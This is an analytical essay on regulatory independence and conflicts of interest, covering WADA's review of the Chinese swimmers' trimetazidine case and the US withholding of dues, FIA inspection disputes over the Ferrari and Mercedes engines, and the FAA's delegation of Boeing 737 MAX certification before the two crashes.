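The Chinese case began at a national competition in Shijiazhuang, where testers took 60 urine samples from 39 swimmers around New Year 2021. The Beijing laboratory found trimetazidine, a heart drug on the banned list, in 28 samples from 23 swimmers. The amounts were tiny, below one nanogram (a billionth of a gram) per millilitre in 22 of the samples and 1.7 nanograms at most.

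CHINADA told WADA in March that it thought the results were abnormal and would investigate. About two months after the meet, Chinese authorities took 910 samples from the hotel where most of the swimmers had stayed. They found traces of the drug on seasoning trolleys, in a kitchen drain and in a ventilation hood, but none in food. They did not find out how the drug had got there. The nearest factory making it was more than 200 kilometres away, and they did not identify any hotel worker who took it.

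On 15 June CHINADA decided that the swimmers had unknowingly eaten contaminated food and had committed no violation. It had never formally notified them of a charge or suspended them while it investigated, although the rules required both. Several swam at the Tokyo Olympics that summer, and some won medals.

WADA received a draft of the decision on 31 May and did not comment on it. After the final version arrived, its science director, Olivier Rabin, obtained data from the drug's manufacturer and estimated that each swimmer would have had to swallow "a few micrograms". That seemed a lot for contamination, and he doubted the Chinese explanation, which a colleague also found hard to believe. But neither thought WADA could disprove it, and WADA's outside lawyers advised against an appeal. WADA closed the case on 31 July, four days before the deadline.

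The swimming federation, then called FINA, had filed a provisional appeal to avoid missing its own deadline, but withdrew it after a scientific adviser judged contamination the more likely explanation. The public did not learn of the case until ARD and the *New York Times* reported it in April 2024, according to Dawn's *Final report clears WADA over China swimmers*.

### How strong is the contamination theory?

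Cottier hired a French specialist, Xavier Declèves, to assess the science. Declèves ruled out a normal dose during the competition, but a course of the drug that ended five to 11 days earlier could have left similar traces. He saw no pharmacological reason to prefer either explanation.

Other evidence makes an earlier course somewhat less likely. The only swimmer who tested positive on all three days had tested negative on 22 December, and the concentration of the drug rose slightly from day to day, whereas traces of an old course should fade. The rise is weak evidence, though, because the swimmer's urine may have been less diluted on the later days. Differences in dilution could also explain why some swimmers were positive one day and negative the next, although Cottier's legal expert thought small, repeated doses might produce the same pattern. WADA replied that the smallest effective dose,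 according to the manufacturer's data, was 7.5 milligrams, far more than the doses WADA had estimated.

The hotel matters too. USADA, which has published replies to WADA's arguments, disputes how much it tells us. WADA points out that three of the tested swimmers stayed elsewhere and all three were negative. If the 23 positives had been scattered at random among the 39 swimmers, the chance of this would be

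(16 × 15 × 14) / (39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 6%

This favours the hotel theory a little. But according to ARD, the only swimmers who stayed elsewhere belonged to a single local team, so a doping scheme run through certain clubs could produce the same result. The swimmers who tested positive came from seven clubs, which WADA's supporters take as evidence against a common scheme. USADA asks why some hotel guests tested negative, and notes that WADA never investigated how the drug reached the kitchen.

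### What Cottier cleared and criticised

WADA asked Cottier whether there was any sign of bias towards China or improper interference, and whether the decision not to appeal was reasonable. He found no sign of bias and judged the decision reasonable. *Investigation report in relation to 28 positive tests for Trimetazidine* (2024), a published summary, quotes him as saying that WADA had worked "autonomously, independently and professionally". He regretted that CHINADA had not applied some of the rules but thought this did not change the outcome.

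Cottier was more critical of how WADA had worked. He called its silence about CHINADA's breaches "curious". He thought that after the April letter, its legal and scientific departments had each waited for another to act. He was not satisfied by WADA's defence that no rule obliged it to respond, given its role as the chief guardian against doping. WADA had also produced no formal document setting out its decision, so he had to reconstruct events from long email chains.

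Cottier's legal expert, the Geneva lawyer Pierre Ducret, went further and described the failure to notify the swimmers as a fundamental violation. He considered WADA's inquiries normal for such a case but suggested that, given its staff's doubts, WADA could have hired independent scientists or used its own investigations department. It could also have filed a provisional appeal, as FINA did. Ducret thought that 70 days between the tests and the results was too long, but Cottier excused the delay because of the pandemic.

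WADA had appointed Cottier and supplied his evidence. Its general counsel, who had helped review the same case as an outside lawyer in 2021, sorted the emails and attached files for him. Cottier recognised the risk and had forensic experts at the University of Lausanne compare the selection with WADA's wider searches and run new searches. They found some more documents, and Cottier concluded that the gaps did not matter. This was a serious check on the documents, but he did not formally interview the staff who had made the decision. He thought interviews were unnecessary because the file was complete and Declèves had agreed with WADA's scientists.

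Cottier also declined to decide whether the swimmers had doped, because only CAS could do that. Both sides have sometimes overlooked this limit. CHINADA (2024) claimed the report made clear that the positives were due to group contamination, which Cottier had not set out to establish.

### The case for WADA and the case against it

WADA's best argument is that an appeal would have achieved little. WADA could not rebut the contamination theory, so it would have had to concede that the swimmers were not at fault, and they would have gone to Tokyo anyway. Its outside counsel had advised that it would lose, according to a statement quoted by Swimming World. WADA also says it has never appealed merely to turn a decision not to pursue a case into a finding of a violation without fault. It says it never comments on draft decisions, including this one, because an anti-doping agency could use the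 comments against WADA in a later appeal.

WADA can also point to a precedent for its treatment of China. In 2011, 109 young footballers at a tournament in Mexico tested positive for clenbuterol from contaminated meat. No one suspended them or held hearings, and WADA did not appeal. But farmers in Mexico were known to give clenbuterol to cattle, whereas nobody had recorded a group contamination with trimetazidine before the Chinese case.

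Critics think that WADA too easily accepted the word of a national agency that had broken the rules in its own athletes' favour. Even an appeal that ended without bans would have brought the case before arbitrators, who might have disqualified the swimmers' results from the January meet. The case would probably also have been made public, although WADA doubts that this would have happened before the Games. USADA responded to Cottier's interim findings by arguing that WADA had "handcuffed" him with a narrow brief and too little time. It later objected that he had not interviewed the staff and had taken facts from CHINADA without verifying them.

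On 16 June 2021, the day after CHINADA's decision, WADA's director general spoke by telephone with China's vice-minister of sport about the Beijing laboratory. The vice-minister, who sat on WADA's board, brought up the swimmers and offered China's cooperation. A written record of the call survives, and Cottier found no undue interference. Even so, the call makes WADA look less independent, because an official from the country under review sat on its board and raised the case with its director general.

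ABC News' *Lawyer says Chinese doping case handled 'reasonably'* reports that, after the final report, the director general accepted that there were lessons to learn, while USADA's head, Travis Tygart, said the report confirmed his concerns. WADA formed a working group to act on the findings of Cottier and of the swimming federation's review. The group delivered its report, *Working Group on the Cottier Report Implementation* (2024), that December.

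### The United States stops paying

The US government withheld its WADA dues in 2024 under President Biden, and in 2025 and 2026 under President Trump. By November 2026 it owed $11.4 million, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). WADA's rules bar countries that do not pay from its main decision-making bodies, so the United States also lost its place on the Executive Committee.

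The condition became law in February 2026. AP's *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand* (2026) reports that Congress blocked that year's payment until outside auditors and anti-doping experts show that WADA's governing bodies are "operating consistent with their duties". WADA refused. In a statement carried by Hindustan Times' *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues*, it said that governments had agreed from the start to pay without conditions, and that there would be "chaos" if each added its own. It also listed the checks it already undergoes, including yearly audits by the accounting firm PwC, an internal auditor and a risk committee. The checks it named mostly cover money and management, and none would obviously show Congress whether WADA had handled a doping case properly.

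The missing dues could cost WADA twice their value, because the Olympic movement matches what governments pay. The American bill for 2026 was about $4 million, so WADA stood to lose up to $8 million, around 14% of a $56.3 million budget. In February Bańka called the agency "financially very stable". *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) reports that by November WADA's risk committee ranked the agency's finances as its biggest risk. WADA has cut research funding, left posts vacant and postponed projects, but its 2027 budget is 8.5% higher than its 2026 budget. Russia has not paid either, but says sanctions prevent its banks from transferring the money.

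### Accountability or political pressure?

Those who see the withholding as accountability can point out that Congress has asked for an audit, not a ban on any swimmer. Both parties support the demand, so it is hard to dismiss as one president's quarrel. WADA chose the only outside reviewer of its conduct and set his questions, and a government that finds this inadequate has few other ways to insist on a second review. According to Lrytas' *Už olimpinės širmos* (2026), Tygart calls an audit by outside experts elementary and asks what WADA fears it would reveal.

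On the other reading, a rich country is using money to pressure WADA. The United States competes with China for swimming medals and will host the Summer Olympics in 2028. It rejected the conclusions of one review and is withholding money until it gets another. If this works, China or Russia could attach conditions of their own the next time WADA punishes their athletes. The IOC has also used leverage. When it awarded the 2034 Winter Games to Salt Lake City in July 2024, it added a clause allowing it to take the Games away if the United States undermined WADA's authority.

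The demand for an audit is reasonable, and WADA would have a stronger case if it had offered one on terms that all its funders could accept. But the American law is a poor way to get an audit, because it releases the money only if the audit shows that WADA is doing its duty. The auditors would know that a critical audit would leave WADA unpaid, and so would WADA when it negotiated their access. Paying WADA for cooperating with the audit, whatever the result, would influence the findings less.

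Through withholding, the United States has also lost influence over reforms. Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a WADA working group recommended keeping host countries' agencies out of planning tests, choosing athletes and managing results at major events. The draft rules described in Xinhua's *WADA proposes anti-doping rule changes for host nations at major events* (2026) covered only the Olympics, the Paralympics and senior world championships in Olympic sports. The version the Executive Committee approved in September covers only the Olympics and Paralympics, and lets federations decide about their own events. Host-country staff may still test their compatriots where using other staff is impractical. The rules remove one obvious conflict of interest, but they would not have prevented the swaps at Sochi, which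 happened in the laboratory after collection.

The American drug-policy director, Sara Carter, opposed the change because of its cost and the difficulties it could create for Los Angeles in 2028. *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says she wrote to the IOC's president asking the IOC's representatives to vote against the change. The United States no longer had a vote, and the committee approved the change unanimously.

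## Technical inspection in Formula One

In Formula One, the top level of single-seater motor racing, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA) writes the technical rules, inspects the cars and judges breaches. Unlike factories in Gujarat, which could choose their auditors, teams cannot pick a lenient inspector. But teams know their cars much better than the FIA does, and they help write the rules.

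### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

The FIA is a non-profit association of 246 organisations, mostly national motoring clubs and sports federations (FIA, 2026). These members elect its president. Its World Motor Sport Council approves technical regulations, which FIA engineers draft in consultation with the teams. The engineers also consult a committee of engine manufacturers on engine rules, and the manufacturers' votes can change a rule.

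Before the season, each manufacturer sends the FIA a dossier on its engine for approval, a process called homologation. At races, FIA inspectors weigh and measure cars, test fuel and read data from sensors. If something looks wrong, they report it to the stewards, a panel of officials who hear the team and decide on a penalty. Teams can also lodge protests against each other. At Abu Dhabi in 2019, inspectors found that the amount of fuel in Charles Leclerc's Ferrari was "significantly different" from what the team had declared. Ferrari paid a €50,000 fine, but Leclerc kept his third place, according to RacingNews365.

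The International Court of Appeal hears appeals, and its decisions are final on nearly everything except doping. Under its statutes, the FIA (2026) also has an International Tribunal, which hears disciplinary cases that the stewards do not. Both courts belong to the FIA, whose president hires, dismisses and directs its staff.

The FIA's statutes list members' subscriptions, investment income and various fees among its sources of money. Formula One brings in entry and licence fees, as well as payments from the American company Liberty Media, which leases the championship's commercial rights. The FIA therefore depends on the championship more than on any one team, though a big manufacturer could still hurt it by leaving the sport. The FIA made an operating profit of €6.7 million in 2025, after a loss of €24 million in 2021.

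### Why the teams know more

An engine manufacturer spends years on a design and knows what every part is for, while the inspectors see only a dossier, some sensor readings and whatever they have time to take apart. Autosport's *FIA's engine compromise* notes that pistons and connecting rods may now consist of many 3D-printed layers, so measuring a cold part may reveal little about how it behaves in a race.

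The movement of staff between teams gives the FIA some help with enforcement. An engineer who changes teams may bring knowledge of the old team's secrets, and the new team has a strong incentive to tell the inspectors. In auditing, by contrast, shared careers can make the tester too sympathetic to the client.

### The Ferrari settlement

In 2019 several teams complained to the FIA about Ferrari's speed. They suspected that its engine was exceeding the fuel flow limit, according to DW's *Ferrari under suspicion for alleged engine cheating* (2020). More fuel per second means more power, so each car carried a sensor to measure the flow. A sensor that takes readings at intervals could in theory miss a surge between readings.

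Later that season the FIA issued directives on what teams could do with their sensors, and it added a second fuel-flow sensor for 2020. Autosport observed that Ferrari's advantage on the straights shrank at about the time of the directives. The timing suggests the directives may have contributed, but rivals were also improving their cars.

On 28 February 2020 the FIA announced that it had reached a settlement with Ferrari and that the terms would remain confidential. Ferrari had agreed to help the FIA monitor all engines better and to assist its research on carbon emissions and sustainable fuels. The FIA did not say in the announcement whether Ferrari's engine had been legal.

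All seven teams that did not use Ferrari engines (McLaren, Mercedes, Racing Point, Red Bull, Renault, AlphaTauri and Williams) replied on 4 March that they were "surprised and shocked" and strongly objected to a confidential deal. The FIA gave its reasons the next day in a statement reproduced in *FIA “not fully satisfied” that Ferrari power unit was legal* (Cooper, 2020). It suspected that Ferrari's engine had not always stayed within the rules, which Ferrari denied. The FIA was "not fully satisfied" but thought it could not produce "unequivocal evidence of a breach", and it wanted to avoid long litigation with an uncertain outcome. Its disciplinary rules allowed settlements and kept their terms confidential.

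There is a reasonable case for settling. If the FIA had prosecuted and lost, it would have spent months in court for nothing, and the judgment might have encouraged other teams to try the same thing. By settling, it got Ferrari's help with monitoring, which may have included knowledge that the FIA's own engineers lacked. Regulators in many fields settle cases for similar reasons.

The FIA's account of the evidence is less convincing. Formula One's technical regulations required each team to satisfy the inspectors that its car complied at all times, much as an athlete who tests positive for a banned drug must explain how it got into her sample. The FIA was not satisfied, yet it wrote as if it had to prove the breach beyond doubt. Perhaps it feared that its appeal court would not strip a team of results on suspicion alone, but it could have said so.

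Secrecy made the settlement much harder to defend. Outsiders could not judge whether Ferrari had given up enough, or whether a smaller team would have got the same deal. The other teams did not learn which design the FIA had objected to, so they could not be sure what the rules allowed. If Ferrari was innocent, the secrecy hurt it too, because it had no chance to disprove the suspicion. The FIA could have published the suspected breach, the main evidence and the terms, while withholding the drawings to protect Ferrari's trade secrets.

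### An engine that passes when cold

In 2026 the teams argued about an engine that had passed its test. The dispute concerned the compression ratio, which compares the volume of a cylinder when the piston is at the bottom with the volume left when it is at the top:

compression ratio = (volume the piston sweeps + volume left at the top) / volume left at the top

A higher compression ratio squeezes the fuel and air harder and gets more power from the same fuel. New rules for 2026 cut the limit from 18:1 to 16:1, partly to make the sport easier for new manufacturers to enter. Very small changes in cylinder volume affect the ratio. In a 1.6-litre engine with six cylinders, each piston sweeps about 267 cubic centimetres. The volume left at the top is 267 / 15, or 17.8 cubic centimetres, at a ratio of 16:1, and 267 / 17, or 15.7, at 18:1, a difference of less than half a teaspoon.

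The original rule limited the compression ratio to 16.0, measured "at ambient temperature", meaning with the engine cold. Maher quotes the rule in *Mercedes F1 2026 compression ratio debate nears boiling point ahead of homologation*; it had each manufacturer write its own measuring procedure, which the FIA then approved. A manufacturer could therefore pass the test with an engine whose ratio rose as it warmed up.

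Rivals believed that Mercedes had built an engine whose compression ratio was higher when hot than when cold, and there were two theories about how it worked. One was that the piston and connecting rod expanded with heat and left less room at the top of the cylinder. The other, which *F1 compression ratio saga* describes, was that a narrow hole connected the cylinder to a small extra chamber in the cylinder head. The chamber counted towards the cylinder's volume when the engine was cold, but at high temperatures the hole was too narrow for the chamber to fill, so the working volume was smaller and the ratio higher. Someone who knew the project reportedly moved to another team and leaked the idea.

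Some rivals claimed that the engine reached a compression ratio of 18:1 when hot, but nobody proved it, and Autosport thought the real difference was much smaller. Estimates of the benefit ranged from almost nothing to several tenths of a second per lap, which is a lot in Formula One.

Mercedes insisted that its engine was legal and that it had kept the FIA informed throughout development. Its team principal, Toto Wolff, called the affair a "storm in a teacup", according to Autosport's *Why the FIA is putting Mercedes' F1 engine solution to a vote*. Audi, Ferrari and Honda wrote jointly to the FIA asking it to act. Red Bull's engine company had reportedly found a similar trick, but then joined the other three in calling for a hot test, leaving Mercedes as the only one of the five manufacturers not calling for one.

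The FIA's position also changed. Its official responsible for engines had declared the Mercedes design legal, and after a meeting of experts on 22 January the FIA still seemed to see no need for a change. Nikolas Tombazis, its director for single-seater racing, later said that keeping the ratio at 16:1 had been a core aim of the rules, but that their wording left ways around it. He also said that the FIA had never accused anyone of cheating. Nobody claimed that Mercedes had tampered with the test, whereas some makers of building products did tamper with fire tests.

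The FIA first proposed to test engines at 130°C as well as cold from 1 August. The final version brought this forward to 1 June, and GrandPrix247's *FIA announces changes in Formula 1 engine compression measurement from July 2026* reports that the World Motor Sport Council approved it unanimously. Engines had to pass both tests until the end of the year, and from 2027 only the hot test applies. The Race's *F1 moves to ban engine tricks and brings new test forward* reports that Mercedes did not vote against the change and said that it would pass.

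This was a sensible compromise. Mercedes had built an engine that the FIA had approved, and banning it just before the first race would have punished the company for the FIA's poor drafting. But the calendar had seven races before 1 June, and any points won with the trick would stand. The date also suited Mercedes because each driver had three engines for the season. A team would normally introduce the second around then and could include any changes in it.

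The new rule also bans any part that is "designed or functions to increase the compression ratio in operating conditions beyond 16 ...". This ban is harder to design around than a single measurement, but it requires inspectors to work out what a part is for, which the manufacturer knows better than they do.

Even the hot test may have been weaker than it sounds. In November, F1VILÁG's *Véget érhet a Mercedes kettős égésterének története* (2026), a Hungarian report based on Italian press accounts, said that inspectors had no instruments for measuring a hot engine without risking burns. They had to let the cylinder head cool first, which undermines a test meant to measure the ratio in a hot engine. Their checks found nothing irregular. According to the same report, a sensor is expected to measure the ratio while the car is running from 2027, but the FIA had not confirmed this. If the account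 is right, a pass after June is weak evidence that Mercedes never exceeded 16:1 on the track.

### Rivals as watchdogs

Rivals brought both cases to the FIA's attention. In DeAngelo's terms, rivals raise the chance of discovery, because their engineers can guess from a car's speed or sound what another team may be doing, and they gain points and prize money if the inspectors stop it. Residents of a tower block lack the expertise to question its cladding and a racing team's budget to investigate it.

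But a rival wants to win, and an accurate finding is only one way to do that. No team with a Ferrari engine signed the 2020 protest, though those teams had as much interest in clear rules as the others. Mercedes signed it and demanded disclosure, but six years later, when it was the accused, it complained that its rivals were spending too much time on other people's engines. Red Bull's prospects with the trick also explain its change of sides better than a new reading of the rule does. Rivals may exaggerate too, as they may have done with the unproven figure of 18:1.

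Rivals also provide no check on a weak rule when they all benefit from it. The manufacturers were content to write their own measuring procedures until some thought one of them had gained an advantage. If all five had found the same trick, probably none would have complained.

The FIA should treat a rival's complaint as a reason to investigate, then rely on its own measurements. It should also publish enough of the result for the other teams to check, since they are the outsiders best able to spot a mistake. The FIA gave up that check when it kept the details of its Ferrari settlement confidential. Its statutes may also discourage criticism, because the International Tribunal can punish people under its jurisdiction whose words damage the FIA's reputation "without lawful excuse".

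### Who investigates the FIA's president

Teams also need to trust that nobody pressures the officials who decide their complaints. In March 2024 the BBC reported a whistleblower's claim that Mohammed Ben Sulayem, the FIA's president since 2021, had asked officials to cancel a penalty against the driver Fernando Alonso at the 2023 Saudi Arabian Grand Prix. The whistleblower also claimed that he had tried to stop officials approving the circuit for that year's Las Vegas race, and that they were meant to find faults with the track whether or not it had any. The Las Vegas claim appeared in a report from the FIA's compliance officer to its ethics committee, according to RNZ's *FIA head faces more whistleblower allegations* (2024). eNCA noted that nobody had explained why the president would want this, though there was talk of tension between the FIA and Liberty Media, which organised the race.

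The FIA's ethics committee cleared Ben Sulayem on 20 March. TimesLIVE (2024) reports that the FIA's compliance department and outside advisers interviewed 11 witnesses over 30 days, and that the committee unanimously found no evidence for the claims. The stewards had reversed Alonso's penalty after his team challenged it, and Las Vegas got its certificate on time. Neither outcome is suspicious in itself, but the inquiry took place inside the organisation Ben Sulayem ran.

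That December the FIA's members restricted the bodies that could investigate its leaders. The audit committee can now investigate financial matters only at the request of the president of the Senate, the FIA's internal supervisory body. The ethics committee's role shrank to an initial assessment of whether a complaint needs a full investigation, according to The Race's *FIA's justification as controversial proposal is approved*. About 75% voted in favour. The FIA's reasons included stopping leaks to the media, as Autosport's *FIA governance restructure given the green light* describes. Leaks were a real problem for the FIA, but the public had also learned of the claims against its president through a leak. David Richards, the chairman of Motorsport UK, told the BBC that the audit committee should be free to investigate anything it wished, Motorsport Week reported.

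Further changes in June 2025 gave the president, Ben Sulayem, more influence over who sits in the Senate. He won a second term unopposed that December, after would-be challengers said the election rules had kept them off the ballot, according to Associated Press' *Term limits removed for president of auto racing governing body the FIA* (2026). In June 2026 the members abolished the limit of three four-year terms, with over 90% in favour, and tightened the eligibility rules for presidential candidates. *FIA abolishes presidential term limits at Macau meetings* (Cleeren and Vording, 2026) reports that the FIA defended the change on the grounds that its other bodies had no term limits and that members can still vote a president out. An age limit of 70 for candidates remains. Ben Sulayem, who is 64, could have stood again in 2029 under the old rules and would be over 70 at the following election,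 so the change would help him only if members also raised the age limit.

The current statutes create a more immediate problem, because two members of the same "Presidential team" handle ethics reports about each other. When the ethics committee investigates the FIA's president, its report goes to the president of the Senate, who decides whether to act on it. Reports about the president of the Senate go to the FIA's president. The FIA's president also sits in the Senate, can appoint up to four of its 16 members and can dismiss those four every year. With the Senate's agreement, he appoints and dismisses the compliance officer, whose report started the 2024 inquiry.

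The ethics committee can still open an assessment on its own initiative, and it must send a copy of its report to whoever complained. In August 2026 it received a politically sensitive complaint from Ukraine's automobile federation, which accused its Russian counterpart of running offices in occupied Ukrainian territory, according to *Ukraine takes FIA dispute to ethics committee* (2026). Earlier that month the World Motor Sport Council had allowed Russian competitors to race under their own flag again. If the committee investigates in depth, it will send its report to the two presidents.

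## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

In American aviation, many of the people who check an aircraft work for the company that builds it, unlike Formula One inspectors, who work for the FIA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, authorises these company employees to act on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

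### Inspectors on the manufacturer's payroll

An aircraft needs several approvals. A type certificate confirms that the design meets the safety rules, and a production certificate confirms that the factory can build the design reliably. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

The FAA can delegate parts of this work to a company under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The company sets up a unit of engineers and inspectors, who examine data from its other engineers and decide whether the aircraft complies. Members of the unit legally represent the FAA, although Boeing employs and pays them, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a commentator's account on View from the Wing. The FAA decides which tasks to delegate and audits the unit.

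The FAA used to appoint such representatives individually, and they reported to FAA engineers. After Boeing joined the ODA programme in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to Boeing managers. Boeing calls them authorised representatives. Boeing's ODA unit resembles ISO's Type non-A inspection body, which can belong to the company whose products it inspects.

The FAA delegates certification work mainly because there is so much of it. According to View from the Wing, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 to 45,000 engineers. In March 2019 Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. Boeing's engineers also know the design better than any outsider.

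After the crashes, the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The team's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes delegation as common practice among most of the world's aviation authorities. It adds that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety, provided the regulator stays closely involved.

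### Two crashes

The MAX was the fourth generation of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger, repositioned engines made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose rose too far, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It took readings from one of the two angle-of-attack sensors on the fuselage, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air.

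*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest public account of what followed and drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people. The same fault had appeared on the previous flight. That crew survived because a third pilot in the cockpit realised what was happening and told them to cut the power to the stabiliser, but the captain did not mention this in the maintenance log.

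On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings after a normal take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

Other things went wrong besides certification. The Lion Air sensor was a refurbished part, and the FAA later revoked the certificate of the company that had rebuilt it. Investigators also found that photographs meant to document the sensor's installation showed a different aircraft. But sensors fail, and certification should ensure that an aircraft can survive when one does.

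### How MCAS grew

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. Because a control surface has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, Boeing increased the most that MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from about 0.6 degrees to about 2.5.

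Two senior managers approved the redesign in March 2016. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, information about it reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments, and Boeing did not update all the certification documents when the design changed. The transportation department's inspector general also found that Boeing had not reported the scope and possible safety effects of its changes, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). The review team thought that FAA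 engineers would probably have demanded a separate analysis of this new use of the stabiliser had they known the details. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose.

The FAA's Boeing office delegated a high percentage of the MAX approvals to the company's unit, which made it less likely that an FAA engineer would understand the design as a whole. The *New York Times* reported in July 2019 that the delegated approvals eventually included MCAS.

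### Why the safety assessment missed one failed sensor

The FAA's rules require that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as "hazardous", one step below catastrophic. With that rating, a system that depended on one sensor could be acceptable if the probability of a dangerous failure was no more than 1 in 10 million.

Boeing's calculation gave credit for the small chance, 1 in 1,000, that the aircraft would be flying in an unusual part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres:

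chance of unusual flight × chance of system failure = 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

With that credit, MCAS could fail a thousand times as often and still meet the target. The review team objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant to support this kind of calculation. The credit is also hard to justify for a faulty sensor, which can indicate that the nose is too high in any kind of flight. Both accidents began soon after take-off.

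Boeing also assumed that a pilot would recognise a false activation within one second and respond three seconds later. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. But in a simulator in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had described the result as "catastrophic". Ten seconds would have been long enough for the redesigned MCAS to make its full 2.5-degree movement.

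The review team found no studies that supported the four-second figure. The figure came from guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming, whereas an airline crew has to identify the fault amid several alarms. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took much longer.

Boeing also did not repeat its failure analysis after the redesign. If a pilot corrected the stabiliser with the electric switches, MCAS could activate again and move it by the full amount once more. One faulty sensor could therefore cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. FAA (2022), the agency's summary of its own review, lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the power of MCAS over the stabiliser as separate safety issues.

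### What the authorised representatives knew

In 2015, one of Boeing's representatives asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation. Boeing colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted the concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA. The House committee found that at least four representatives knew about the ten-second test, and it found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

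Other representatives agreed to decisions that left the FAA less informed. At a June 2013 meeting, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and a representative agreed. In August 2017, Boeing discovered that a cockpit alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. A representative accepted a plan to delay the repair until 2020, and Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the fault until after the Lion Air crash.

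The committee concedes that not all of this broke FAA rules, but it still fits DeAngelo's distinction between discovering a breach and reporting it. Working inside Boeing helped the representatives discover problems, but reporting them would have meant reporting the company that controlled their pay and careers.

Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with grievances may be more likely to answer the survey, so the true shares could be lower. They could also be higher, because the survey came from the representatives' employer and those who feared retaliation had good reason not to answer honestly.

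### Concealment, lost expertise or pressure

The evidence for deliberate concealment is strongest on pilot training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $391 million on sales to Southwest alone. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who set training requirements. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud the following year.

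Concealment is a weaker explanation for the design itself. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he was telling the truth, Boeing's management did not understand the danger well enough to hide it. Boeing also told the committee that no rule required it to share the documents recording the ten-second test.

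The second explanation is that the FAA lacked the expertise to ask the right questions. Its Boeing office had to supervise the company's representatives and certify whatever the FAA had not delegated to them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some of the office's engineers had limited knowledge of key parts of the MAX, and that the FAA had very few specialists in how pilots interact with automated systems. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

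Delegation can make such a shortage worse, because engineers learn a technology by working on it. A regulator that delegates one project may have to delegate the next because nobody on its staff has learned to do the work. The review team seems to have had this danger in mind when it recommended that the FAA have enough experienced engineers to keep any task it wanted to. Money alone would not fix the shortage quickly, since new recruits would need years of practice.

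The third explanation is management pressure, for which there is evidence at both Boeing and the FAA. Boeing's MAX managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours from the aircraft's electronics testing to save money. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour on some design questions, including lightning protection on the Boeing 787.

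In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff from February 2020, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, 43% thought it delegated too much, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason colleagues did not report problems. The survey took place after the crashes, when confidence in the agency was probably at its lowest.

The House committee calls the result regulatory capture. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But criticism of the FAA came from both parties. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, reported that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the MAX was grounded. It also said senior FAA leaders may have obstructed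 the inspector general's inquiry.

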